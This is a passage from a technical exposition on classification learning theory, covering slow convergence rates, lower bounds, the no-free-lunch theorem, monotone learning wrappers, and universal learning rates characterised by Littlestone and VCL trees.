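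Cover proved that for any rule and any δ > 0, there is a distribution on which the expected error exceeds L* by at least 1/n^δ for infinitely many n. With δ = 0.01, this bound is still 10% at n = 10¹⁰⁰. But 1/log n falls more slowly than every power of n, so a rule could still have a universal rate of 1/log n. Devroye excluded this possibility by replacing 1/n^δ with any sequence that tends to 0.

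"Infinitely many n" is a weaker conclusion than "every n", because a learning curve can go up as well as down. A rule could have a large error at n = 10, 10¹⁰⁰, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and so on, and a small one at the sizes in between. The 1996 version rules this out because its bound holds for every n.

### Lower bounds for a class of known size

The slow rates concern problems where any labelling is possible. If we know the true labelling belongs to a class with finite VC dimension V, the error can converge at a uniform rate. Antos and Lugosi cite a rule by David Haussler and colleagues whose expected error is at most V/n for every distribution with such a labelling.

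No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, quote the matching lower bound. For any rule and any n of at least V − 1, there is a distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly, but on which

E L_n ≥ (V − 1)/(2en) × (1 − 1/n).

The proof again uses random labels. It takes V inputs that the class can label in every possible way, assigns probability 1/n to each of V − 1 of them, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. Each rare input is missing from the training set with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, and the rule's prediction for a missing input is no better than a guess.

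For V = 11 and n = 1,000, the lower bound is 0.18% and the upper bound is 1.1%. As in Devroye's first result, the bad distribution changes with n. If the memorising rule is trained on 10,000 examples from the distribution that was bad for n = 1,000, its expected error is about 0.00002%, because it has almost certainly seen all ten rare inputs. The lower bound of 0.018% at n = 10,000 requires a distribution whose rare inputs are ten times rarer.

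Devroye and Lugosi also give a lower bound on the probability of drawing a bad training set. With V = 11 and between 15 and 83 examples, every rule has a distribution on which its error is at least 1% with probability at least 5%.

When even the best classifier in the class has an error rate L above 0, the worst-case excess falls more slowly, at order √(LV/n), as in the first section. The proof replaces the fixed labels of the rare inputs with labels that are 1 only slightly more or less often than 0, so seeing such an input once is no longer enough to determine its best label. Getting within ε of the best classifier's error rate requires on the order of V/ε examples when L is 0 but LV/ε² when L is larger. The constants in the 1995 bounds are small, and Audibert's *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* improves them considerably.

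If V is infinite, the class can label arbitrarily many inputs in every possible way. We can then repeat the proof of Devroye's first result with those inputs, so for every n, some distribution gives an expected error close to 1/2.

### Lower bounds with one distribution

The slow rates do not apply to every class of infinite VC dimension. Antos and Lugosi consider the class of all finite sets of numbers, where numbers in the set have label 1 and all others have label 0. Its VC dimension is infinite because any finite collection of points can be labelled in every way. But if a rule predicts 1 only for numbers that appear with label 1 in the training data, its error falls exponentially for every distribution. This is because the true set is finite, so a large enough sample contains every member that has positive probability.

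The error also falls exponentially for any finite class that contains the true labelling, however large its VC dimension. ERM can err only if some wrong classifier in the class agrees with every training example, and the probability that a given wrong classifier does so shrinks by a constant factor with each added example. So whether the VC dimension is finite or infinite does not determine how fast the error falls on a fixed distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) establishes which classes force arbitrarily slow rates.

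Antos and Lugosi prove that, for many familiar classes, some single distribution keeps the error from falling faster than 1/n. The simplest is the class of thresholds. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 up to an unknown threshold z and 0 beyond it. After n examples, we know only that z lies between two neighbouring training inputs. If z is also random and spread evenly, the best guess is the midpoint between them, and the expected error is 1/(2(n + 2)), or 0.5% with 98 examples.

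With k separate intervals, each with its own threshold, the average error is about k/(2n) for large n. To get from this average to one fixed set of thresholds, Antos and Lugosi need to rule out what happened with the single spammer. They show that the part of the error from inputs next to a threshold is at most about four times its average for any thresholds, so a few exceptional thresholds can't account for the whole average. Therefore, for any rule, some fixed set of thresholds keeps the expected error above 0.99 × k/(2n) for infinitely many n, and any factor below 1 could replace the 0.99.

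The same bound holds for linear classifiers, balls, ellipsoids, boxes and some neural networks, with k close to the number of parameters. When V equals k, this lower bound is within a factor of about two of the upper bound V/n. As in Devroye's theorem, the bad distribution stays the same for all n, but here the error can fall like 1/n because the class is much smaller.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

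The result most often mentioned alongside Devroye's is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning rules by their off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs not in the training set. If there are finitely many inputs, but more than there are training examples, every learning rule has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2 when averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight.

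This holds for the same reason as Devroye's first result. For any training set, half of the labellings that agree with it give an unseen input the label 1, and half give it 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a learner that classifies bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not by three yes-or-no features, which make eight kinds of bowl. If six kinds are in the training set, four labellings of the other two remain possible. Any rule gets both right under one of these labellings, one right under two, and neither right under one.

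Excluding the training inputs from the error rate makes a large difference. With 900 training examples and the 1,000 equally likely inputs of the earlier example, the memorising rule has an average error of 20.3%, and a rule that returns the opposite of each memorised label has an average error of 79.7%. Both have an off-training-set error of 50%. Wolpert's equality between rules therefore does not hold for the ordinary error rate, which Devroye's theorems use.

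Wolpert's theorem also concerns an average over problems at a single sample size. It does not produce one problem on which a rule stays bad as n grows, so it has no bearing on rates of convergence. Unlike Devroye's theorems, it compares rules with each other. One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, which picks the learning method with the lowest error on held-out examples. Averaged over all labellings, picking the method with the highest held-out error gives the same off-training-set error.

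R. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that giving all labellings equal weight in the average amounts to assuming that the labels of unseen inputs are coin tosses, whatever the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this assumption makes learning impossible, so it is no surprise that all rules do equally badly, and they put the burden on Wolpert to justify the equal weights. Wolpert replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the equal weights are a tool for proving results about other weightings, not a recommendation. On this view, anyone who defends a particular rule by pointing out that the real world is not uniform must still show that the departure from uniformity favours that rule. This seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that all rules are equivalent.

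Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a version that needs no weights. For every rule that uses only the data, there is a problem on which it does badly while some other rule does well. They cite a theorem of this kind from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. If the training set is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every rule there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 1/4 and another rule's is zero. This is close to Devroye's first result, where the bound ½(1 − 1/K)^n with K = 2n is 25% at n = 1 and rises towards 30.3% as n grows.

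They add that ERM becomes a rule of this kind only once someone supplies a model class, and that its guarantee is relative to the best classifier in that class. The VC bound therefore holds even on Devroye's distributions.

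## Can a consistent classifier be guaranteed never to get worse?

The error of a universally consistent rule converges to the Bayes error, but Devroye proved that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. It might still be possible to guarantee that the error never rises as training data is added. Devroye and colleagues call a rule smart if it is monotone for every distribution.

### Smart rules and the 1996 conjecture

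A smart rule can be useless. For example, a rule that ignores the inputs and always answers with the most common training label is smart if it breaks ties with the coin toss described earlier. If it answers 0 on a tie, as in the 1996 book, its error can rise with more data. A histogram rule whose cells never change is also smart if it tosses a coin for ties and empty cells, because each cell takes its own majority vote.

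The nearest-neighbour rule is not smart. In the book's example, a share p of all examples lie exactly at 0 and have label 1. The rest have label 0 and are spread evenly between −1000 and 1000. The expected error is 2p(1 − p) with one training example and

2p(1 − p) × (5(1 − p)/8 + 1/2)

with two, which is higher whenever p is below 1/5. For p = 0.1, the error develops as follows:

| Training examples | Expected error |
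|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 16.4% |

The second training example lowers the error on inputs at 0 from 90% to 81%, because the training set is more likely to include one of them. But it raises the error on all other inputs, which are nine times as common, from 10% to 12.25%. If the training set has one example of each kind, the rule mislabels five eighths of the inputs with label 0, because the example at 0 is their nearer neighbour. As n grows further, the error tends to 0.

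A universally consistent rule has to keep changing its cells to capture ever finer detail. Devroye and colleagues noticed that monotonicity may fail exactly when the cells change. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart, and the conjecture stood for 25 years.

### How splitting a cell can raise the error

Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved it with a histogram-type rule that is careful about when it splits a cell. Write L(p, n) for the expected error in a cell where a share p of labels are 1 and an odd number n of training labels vote. With n = 2k + 1, two more votes lower the error by

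L(p, n) − L(p, n + 2) = C(n, k) (1 − 2p)² (p(1 − p))^(k+1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is never negative, so more votes in a fixed cell do no harm.

Splitting the cell is more dangerous. Suppose that 99% of the examples in a cell always have label 0, and that the other 1% lie in a small region where the label is 1 with probability 30%. Predicting 0 everywhere is best and gives an error of 0.300%. With three votes in the whole cell, the majority is almost always 0, and the expected error is 0.303%. Now split off the small region and give each part five votes. The majority in the small region is 1 about 16% of the time, and the expected error rises to 0.365%, even though it takes around 500 training examples to get five in that region. Requiring more votes per cell does not solve the problem, because it recurs with a still smaller region.

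The problem arises only when p is close to 0 or 1. For p between ε and 1 − ε, Pestov proves that any split is safe if every new cell gets enough votes, and the number needed depends only on n and ε. Over most of this range, the old cell's error exceeds the smaller of p and 1 − p by a definite amount, and with enough votes the error after the split exceeds it by less. (Close to one half this excess vanishes, but there L(p, n) curves downwards as a function of p, which makes splitting harmless.)

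### Pestov's rule

The rule treats the input space as a circle and its cells as arcs. This is possible even for inputs with many features, because the proof never uses distances. The rule works in stages, each with its own fresh examples:

1. One training input, without its label, becomes a possible cutting point.
2. A testing block gives an estimate of the share of label 1 in each current arc.
3. If that share lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, the rule cuts the arc at every possible cutting point inside it. Otherwise it leaves the arc whole.
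4. A separate labelling block supplies the votes that decide the label of each arc.

If any arc has too few examples for a reliable test or vote, the rule keeps its previous classifier. It also ignores examples from an incomplete stage, so the error can change only at the end of a stage.

The test in step 3 can mistakenly split an arc with p close to 0, but this happens so rarely that the gain from extra votes outweighs the risk. For instance, if p = 0.01, the old arc has three votes, and ε = 0.1, a testing block with 101 examples in this arc causes a mistaken split with probability about 7 in a billion, while raising the number of votes from three to 101 lowers the error by about 0.0003. Pestov proves that for a large enough block the gain outweighs the risk for all small p at once, because the chance of a mistaken split shrinks as a higher power of p than the gain does.

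As the stages go on, ε tends to 0, so the rule eventually cuts every arc that contains both labels with positive probability. An arc that it never cuts has essentially one label, and the vote picks that label. The rule is therefore universally consistent as well as smart, and it uses no randomness.

Pestov's construction is impractical. Each stage must be long enough to satisfy the conditions on the next, and Pestov gives no explicit formula for these lengths. The construction also produces one particular rule, but most people would like to keep the learner they have and stop it from getting worse.

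### Switching only on good evidence

A wrapper is a procedure that trains an existing learner on growing parts of the data and decides which of the resulting classifiers to use. In the main wrapper of several that Viering and colleagues proposed, data arrive in batches, each split into a training part and a validation part. After each batch, the wrapper trains a new classifier on all the data so far, including earlier validation parts but not the latest one. It then compares the new classifier with the current one on the latest validation part, and switches only if the new one performs significantly better in a statistical test.

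If the test wrongly favours the new classifier with probability at most α, then the error never rises over r rounds with probability at least (1 − α)^r. For α = 0.05 and 150 rounds, this lower bound is only 0.05%, but it assumes the worst case, in which every new classifier is worse. Raising the bound to 95% requires an α of about 0.00034.

Such a strict test needs enough validation data. The wrapper uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples where exactly one of the two classifiers is right. If the new classifier is right on all b of these, the p-value is 2^(−b), so α = 0.00034 requires at least 12 of them. With 11 validation examples per batch, the wrapper could never switch. Viering and colleagues saw it get stuck this way in experiments with small batches and a small α. Their consistency proof requires that long runs without a switch become sufficiently unlikely. Dropping the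 test and switching whenever the new classifier does at least as well satisfies this condition, but leads to many more mistaken switches. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the version with the test raised the error in fewer than 1% of its decisions.

*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) describes a wrapper that needs no validation set. The wrapper runs the base learner on the first example, then on the first two, and so on up to n. At each step it compares the average losses of the new and current classifiers on the examples so far, and it switches only if the new one is better by more than a margin. This margin bounds how far those averages can be from the true losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss never rises once the sample size passes a starting point of order log(1/δ).

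This covers any bounded loss. The examples need not be independent, as long as each classifier's expected loss on the next example is always the same, whatever came before. The method requires n training runs instead of one. Its excess loss over the best classifier in the class is at most three times the base learner's, plus a term that tends to 0. If the data are not independent, the base learner must also return a probability distribution over classifiers that stays reasonably close to one fixed in advance.

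### Why rare mistakes still matter

Both guarantees concern a single run and hold with high probability, which is not enough to make a rule smart because the expected error can still rise. Suppose the current classifier has an error of 10%, the new one has an error of 20%, and the wrapper wrongly switches 1% of the time. The expected error rises to 10.1%. A wrapper can avoid this risk only by never switching, which also prevents it from improving.

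Mhammedi originally also claimed monotonicity in expectation, but Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected loss to rise by up to 1/t^b at sample size t, where the user chooses b. With b = 2, all the rises after the first thousand examples add up to less than 0.001, so the weaker guarantee matters little in practice. Because the theorem still allows rises, it did not settle the question about smart rules.

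*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem with a wrapper that adds random noise to the classifier it chooses, making the output slightly worse than necessary. The wrapper reduces the noise as the sample grows, and the resulting improvement offsets the occasional switch to a worse classifier.

Noise makes a classifier worse only if its error is below one half. The wrapper therefore considers each classifier h together with its opposite, which swaps all the labels, and uses whichever makes fewer mistakes on a fresh block of examples. With ties broken at random, the expected error of this choice is never above one half, and it never rises as the block grows. For two labels, the whole procedure is:

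1. Divide the training set into blocks, each four times as large as the one before, except that the last two are equal. Discard any examples left over.
2. For each block except the last, train the base learner on the earlier blocks and compare the result with the current classifier on this block. For both, count the mistakes of the better of the classifier and its opposite. Switch only if the new one wins by a margin of √(ln(64n)/n) + 2/√n, where n is the size of the block.
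3. On the last block, choose between the final classifier and its opposite. With probability 1/(2√n), ignore the block and toss a coin between the two.

In this recipe, the gain from reducing the noise at least offsets the expected loss from switching to a worse classifier. When the last block grows from 1,024 to 4,096 examples, the probability of a coin toss falls from 1/64 to 1/128. If the current classifier has an error of 10% before the noise, this reduction lowers the expected error by at least 1/128 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.31 percentage points. The probability of switching to a worse classifier is at most 1/128, and a switch can raise the error by at most 0.5 − 0.1, since no choice between a classifier and its opposite is worse than one half on average. The expected loss from wrong switches is therefore also at most 0.31 points. The same reasoning applies to every classifier and every block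 size.

### What the wrapper guarantees and what it costs

For any base learner and any distribution, the wrapper's expected error on m examples never rises as m grows. This error is at most the base learner's expected error at some sample size between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). Applying the wrapper to the k-nearest-neighbour rule with suitable k gives a smart and universally consistent rule. Bousquet and colleagues extend this result to any finite number of labels. The wrapper needs only about log₄ m training runs because the blocks grow quickly.

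The second consequence is that every PAC-learnable class has a monotone learner. A class is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner, given n(ε, δ) examples from any distribution, has error within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, where n(ε, δ) does not depend on the distribution. This is the agnostic definition, which does not assume that any classifier in the class is perfect. With two labels, the PAC-learnable classes are those with finite VC dimension. Applying the wrapper to ERM gives the monotone learner, although its guaranteed excess error shrinks at order √(log m/m) instead of √(1/m).

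For practical use, the margins are large and most of the data go into comparisons:

| Training set | Examples that train the newest classifier | Examples for comparing it | Improvement needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 597 | 85 | 256 | 32.0 points |
| 2,389 | 341 | 1,024 | 16.7 points |
| 9,557 | 1,365 | 4,096 | 8.6 points |
| 38,229 | 5,461 | 16,384 | 4.5 points |

With fewer than 597 examples, even a perfect classifier cannot beat a coin toss by the required margin. Between the sizes in the table, the expected error stays the same. With three labels the margin is much larger. Kam (2023) calculates in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms* that a perfect classifier then needs 38,229 examples to replace one that is wrong two thirds of the time. About 86% of the data is never used to train the newest classifier.

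Kam tried to reduce this drawback by adding a constant number of examples to the validation set at a time. Picking the classifier with the fewest validation mistakes is then monotone for a fixed, finite set of classifiers, if their mistakes are independent and ties are broken at random. But the error could rise when a new classifier was added to the set at each step, as it would be in a real wrapper.

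Extending the wrapper to other losses is also difficult. Bousquet and colleagues' general argument works for bounded losses, but it needs a small set of alternatives around each classifier, with the same average loss whichever classifier one starts from. For the error rate, a classifier and its opposite form such a set, because their error rates always average one half. Squared loss has no obvious equivalent, and Bousquet and colleagues leave open which losses allow the construction. For log loss, Sellke and Yin's theorem shows that maximum likelihood is monotone without a wrapper, but only for the correctly specified models described earlier.

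### Monotone but slow, fast but not monotone

Even a smart rule can converge arbitrarily slowly, because Devroye's theorem applies to every rule. A simple example is the memorising rule, which takes a majority vote among the training labels of each input and tosses a coin for ties and unseen inputs. Its expected error on an input depends only on how many training examples that input has. If a share p of the input's labels are 1, the error is 1/2 with no examples, 2p(1 − p) with one or two, and never rises as more are added. More data never lowers these counts, so the expected error never rises on any distribution. Yet for any sequence chosen in advance, there is a distribution on which the error falls more slowly.

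The coin toss for unseen inputs is essential. Mhammedi cites earlier work showing that a version with a fixed default label is monotone, but when labels are noisy, more training data can make that version worse. If the default is 1 and an input has label 1 in 60% of cases, the first training example for that input raises the expected error on it from 40% to 48%.

Fast convergence does not imply monotonicity either. In the earlier example of ERM with two constant classifiers, where 60% of labels are 1 and ties go to 0, the best error is 40%. The excess over it is at most 0.2 × exp(−0.02n), so it shrinks exponentially. Yet the expected error rises every time n goes from odd to even, for instance from 40.44% at n = 99 to 40.54% at n = 100. Bousquet and colleagues left open whether every PAC-learnable class has some version of ERM that is monotone, and whether monotone learners can match the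 best possible rates.

Monotonicity also does not make the final error low. On the example inbox, always answering with the most common training label is monotone, but its error tends to 43%, compared with a Bayes error of 17%. A monotone learner for the class of thresholds can reach 25% at best.

A wrapper may not preserve the best classifier that its base learner finds. In the motor example, the nearest-average rule has an expected error of 9.0% with one example per class and 45% in the limit. Suppose we put it inside Bousquet and colleagues' wrapper, starting from a classifier that gives every motor the same label. No classifier trained on fewer than 85 examples can win a comparison, and by then the rule finds the good threshold only about 12% of the time. If it does, the wrapper is very likely to keep that threshold. Otherwise, the wrapper almost always ends up with the bad one. The expected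 error never rises, but it falls only from 50% to about 40%. In Kam's experiment on a similar problem, the wrapper also failed to reach the best classifier that the nearest-average rule had produced.

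## Which assumptions give a rate of convergence?

A universally consistent rule can converge arbitrarily slowly whether or not it is monotone, so guaranteeing a rate requires an assumption about the problem. One option is to limit how η(x), the probability of label 1 at x, can vary, which gives a uniform rate over all distributions within the limits. Another is to limit which classifiers can be optimal and let the constants in the rate depend on the distribution.

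### Smooth label probabilities

Since Devroye's slow rates persist even when η has derivatives of every order, a useful smoothness assumption has to fix in advance how steep η can be. For an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant A, it requires

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ A‖x − x′‖^β

for all inputs x and x′. With β = 1 and A = 10, η needs a distance of at least 0.1 to climb from 0 to 1, which rules out stripes of width 0.001. For β above 1, η must also have derivatives, and its Taylor polynomial at x must match η(x′) to within A‖x − x′‖^β.

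Suppose the histogram rule is used with β = 1 and inputs that have d features and fill a cube. The rule's consistency proof bounds the excess error by twice the average distance between the estimated and the true η. Within a cell of side h, η varies by at most order h. The sampling error is of order √(M/n), where M is the number of cells that can contain inputs, here about h^(−d). Smaller cells reduce the variation in η but increase the sampling error. The two balance when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the excess error is then also of order n^(−1/(2+d)).

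For general β the same balance gives a rate of n^(−β/(2β+d)), although for β above 1 the rule has to fit a polynomial around each input instead of a constant in each cell. This rate is slower than n^(−1/2) for every β. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) cites a proof by Yang that no rule can improve on it under the smoothness assumption alone.

### Inputs where the label is almost a coin toss

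A wrong prediction at x adds only |2η(x) − 1| to the error, which is small where η(x) is close to one half. Where η(x) is far from one half, a rough estimate is enough to get the prediction right. Tsybakov's margin condition limits how much of the data lies close to one half without being exactly there. For some constant C and exponent α ≥ 0,

P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

With α = 0, the condition excludes nothing. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the probability is 2t, so α = 1. If η(x) = ½ + 4(x − ½)³, the curve is flat where it crosses one half and stays within t of one half over a length of 2(t/4)^(1/3), so α is only 1/3.

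Suppose the estimate of η is typically off by δ. Most wrong predictions then occur where η is within δ of one half. Such inputs have a probability of at most Cδ^α, and each mistake costs at most 2δ, so the excess error is of order δ^(1+α). Larger errors in the estimate also cause mistakes, but they are exponentially rare. Putting δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)) gives Audibert and Tsybakov's rate:

E L_n − L* ≤ constant × n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

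The constant is the same for all distributions with the same limits on smoothness, margin and density. The density condition requires X to lie in a bounded region that doesn't taper to sharp spikes, and its density there to stay between two fixed positive numbers. These requirements ensure that every input has enough training examples nearby. When αβ is at most d, no rule has a better worst-case rate.

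Without a lower limit on the density, the best possible rate is slower,

n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)),

but it holds for any distribution of inputs over a bounded region.

These results disproved the conjectures that no rate could be faster than 1/n and that rules which estimate η converge more slowly than ERM. Under the density condition, the exponent exceeds 1 when (α − 1)β is greater than d. This can happen only if η does not cross one half inside the region. For example, if the inputs fill a ball and η(x) = ½ − c‖x‖², then α = d/2, and for d of at least 3 the rate can be faster than 1/n. But the Bayes classifier predicts 0 everywhere in this example, so it has no decision boundary.

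Convergence is even faster if η stays at least some fixed distance from one half. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the excess error falls exponentially in this case, for any β, because the estimate only has to be accurate to within that distance. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, with η = 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a histogram with fixed cells of width 0.2 has an excess error of at most 0.9% with 100 examples and 0.013% with 200. Since a smooth η can't jump past one half, the condition generally requires a gap without inputs between the regions where each class is more likely, as in the example.

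### How the number of features slows convergence

With β = 1 and α = 1, the rate under the density condition is n^(−2/(2+d)). The table shows how many times larger the training set has to be to halve the guaranteed excess error.

| Features, d | With the density condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 64 | 91 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ (2⁵¹) | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. With 100 features, someone who starts with a thousand examples would need more than two billion billion. The lower bound shows that every rule faces this problem on some distribution that meets the assumptions.

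More smoothness can compensate for more features, because the exponent, (1 + α)/(2 + d/β), depends on d and β only through their ratio. Ten features with β = 10 give the same rate as one feature with β = 1, and 100 features would need β = 100.

Inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have features. Suppose 100 thermometers monitor a machine, but five settings determine all their readings. The readings lie on a five-dimensional surface in a space of 100 dimensions. A grid with cells of side 0.1 has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, but the surface passes through only 10⁵ of them, up to a constant factor. In the histogram calculation, M is the number of cells that can contain inputs. It therefore grows like h^(−5) instead of h^(−100), and the rate improves from n^(−1/102) to n^(−1/7).

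The margin condition helps here too. Inputs on a smooth k-dimensional surface have no density in the full space, so the density condition fails, but one of Audibert and Tsybakov's theorems does not require it. The theorem uses the complexity of the possible functions η, measured only on inputs that occur. With β = 1, it gives the rate with k in place of d. For the thermometers, halving the excess error then takes 16 times the data. The classifier in the theorem picks from a list of candidates that depends on where the inputs lie, so its designer would have to know the surface, whereas the histogram rule requires only the surface's dimension.

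We can also assume that the boundary between the classes is smooth, instead of assuming that η is. The excess error of ERM over a suitable set of boundaries then converges at a rate of n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)), where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for simpler boundaries. With α = 1 and ρ = ½, halving the excess error takes 3.4 times as much data. This assumption does not avoid the curse of dimensionality, because with more features the boundary has to be smoother to keep ρ below 1.

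We can't confirm from the training set that η is smooth. If η is one half everywhere, the labels are coin tosses and the Bayes error is 50%. Suppose instead that the inputs fall into stripes so narrow that no two examples share one, and each stripe has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss. The training set looks the same, but the Bayes error is 0.

### Rates for a class of possible answers

The second approach makes no assumption about smoothness or density. It assumes that the model class contains classifiers with error rates arbitrarily close to 0, and asks for a universal rate. A class is learnable at rate R if some rule satisfies

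E L_n ≤ C R(cn) for every n,

where C and c may depend on the distribution.

A universal rate can be much faster than a uniform one. In the earlier example, a single spammer sends a share p of the mail, and the error is p(1 − p)^n. For each fixed p, this error falls exponentially as n grows, so the universal rate is exponential. But at any large n, the error is about 0.37/n when p is close to 1/n, so the uniform rate is only 1/n.

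*A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that for any class with at least three classifiers, the best universal rate must be e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. Two kinds of tree determine which rate applies.

### Littlestone trees

In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with one branch for label 0 and one for label 1. For every finite path down from the root, some classifier in the class must give all the labels along it. Thresholds that give label 1 to every x of at least t, where t can be any number between 0 and 1, have a tree that starts like this:

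```
                  x = 1/2
             0 /           \ 1
         x = 3/4           x = 1/4
        0 /   \ 1         0 /   \ 1
     t = 7/8  t = 5/8   t = 3/8  t = 1/8
```

The bottom row gives a fitting threshold for each path. There is always another number between any two, so the tree can continue forever.

If t must be a whole number, no infinite tree exists. If the root is x = 8, for example, then t is at most 8 on the branch with label 1, so at most eight thresholds remain and the branch soon ends. A larger number at the root allows a deeper tree, but the tree is still finite.

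Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have a rate of e^(−n). For whole-number thresholds, a simple rule achieves this. It gives every number label 0 until the training set contains an example with label 1, and then gives label 1 to every number from the smallest such example upwards. Once the training set contains the smallest number with label 1 that ever occurs, the rule makes no more mistakes. The chance that this number is still missing falls exponentially with n.

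For other classes without an infinite tree, the proof starts from a game in which an opponent picks inputs and reveals their labels after the learner has guessed. The learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes, as long as the labels always fit some classifier in the class. On random data, this strategy therefore becomes perfect after some unknown number of examples. The learning rule splits half of its data into batches, runs the strategy on each batch and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. It uses the other half to find a batch size at which nearly all of these classifiers make no mistakes. The probability that the vote is wrong then falls exponentially with the number of batches.

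An infinite Littlestone tree rules out any rate faster than 1/n. Suppose a path is chosen by tossing a coin at each node, and the inputs along it have rapidly falling probabilities. For an input with probability p, a training set of n = 1/p examples has a chance of about 1/e of containing neither that input nor any deeper one. The shallower inputs contain no information about its label, so the rule can only guess. The expected error is therefore at least about p/(2e), or 0.18/n. The proof then shows that on some path the error is of this order for infinitely many n.

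An exponential rate may appear only at very large sample sizes. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to a million, all equally likely, and the threshold is in the middle. With a thousand examples, the simple rule above has an expected error of 0.1%, about the same as on a continuous interval. With a million examples, the error is about one in 1.7 million. It falls exponentially only beyond that, reaching one in 22 billion with ten million examples.

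### VCL trees

A VC-Littlestone tree, or VCL tree, has one input at the root, two at each node of the next level, three at each node below that, and so on. Each node has a branch for every possible labelling of its inputs. As before, some classifier in the class must fit every finite path. The class of all classifiers on the whole numbers has a tree that starts like this:

```
                 {1}
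            0 /       \ 1
        {2, 3}         {2, 3}
     00 01 10 11     00 01 10 11
```

The next level could use {4, 5, 6} at all eight nodes. The class contains every labelling of the whole numbers, so the tree never ends. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so their tree can't reach the second level. The tree for a class of VC dimension V can't have nodes with more than V inputs, so it must end, and the rate for the class is never worse than 1/n.

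An infinite VCL tree makes arbitrarily slow rates unavoidable because its deeper nodes have as many inputs as needed to keep the error high. With n training examples, a single input with probability 1/n adds only about 0.18/n to the expected error, but the contributions of many such inputs add up. With a million examples, about 272,000 inputs with a probability of one in a million each are enough to keep the expected error at 5%.

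If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the class of all measurable classifiers (those with a well-defined error rate) has an infinite VCL tree, because the tree above works for any infinite list of distinct inputs. Universally consistent rules exist for this class, but none has a guaranteed rate of convergence, which recovers Devroye's result for infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye's construction also works for any smaller class that can label every finite part of some infinite list in all possible ways. An infinite VCL tree is a weaker requirement, because the inputs at each node may depend on the labels so far. *A Theory of Universal Learning* gives a class that has an infinite VCL tree but no such list.

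The trees also explain why an infinite VC dimension need not force slow rates. Suppose a company has infinitely many factories, the kth factory has k machines, and all the faulty machines are in the same factory. The VC dimension is infinite because the machines in the kth factory can have any of 2^k patterns of faults. But a single faulty machine identifies the factory and leaves finitely many possible patterns, so there is no infinite Littlestone tree and the rate is e^(−n).

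The class of all finite sets of numbers has an infinite VCL tree. Antos and Lugosi showed that a rule can still learn it exponentially fast if the true set is itself finite. *A Theory of Universal Learning* also includes distributions for which finite sets only come arbitrarily close to the truth. Finite sets can approximate any labelling of an infinite list in this way, so the class then has arbitrarily slow rates, as its infinite VCL tree implies.

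### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption that the class can reach an error of 0. They measure the excess over the best error rate in the class and find four cases:

| Class | Best rate of the excess error |
|---|---|
| Finite, with at least two classifiers | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−o(n)) |
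| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow |

The notation e^(−o(n)) means nearly exponential. For any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some rule has an excess error of at most a constant times e^(−ψ(n)). But no rule achieves an exponential rate on every distribution, because noisy labels make misleading data about rare inputs too likely. If inputs with a total probability of q have wrong labels 20% of the time, the probability that every training label for them is wrong is about 0.2^(qn). With an infinite class, q can be as small as we like, so no positive constant c makes e^(−cn) an upper bound for all distributions.

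The notation o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess error times √n tends to 0 for every distribution. No particular faster rate, such as n^(−0.51), holds for all of them. Consider an input with probability p whose label is 1 slightly more than half of the time. A training set has about pn labels for it, which is too few to detect a bias of order 1/√(pn). Getting the label wrong adds about p/√(pn), or √(p/n), to the error. With p = 1% and a million examples, if the label is 1 in 50.5% of cases, the majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time, and each such mistake adds 0.01 percentage points to the error. For a fixed p, this added error is of order n^(−1/2). p tends to 0 further down an infinite Littlestone tree, but it can do so as slowly as we like compared with n.

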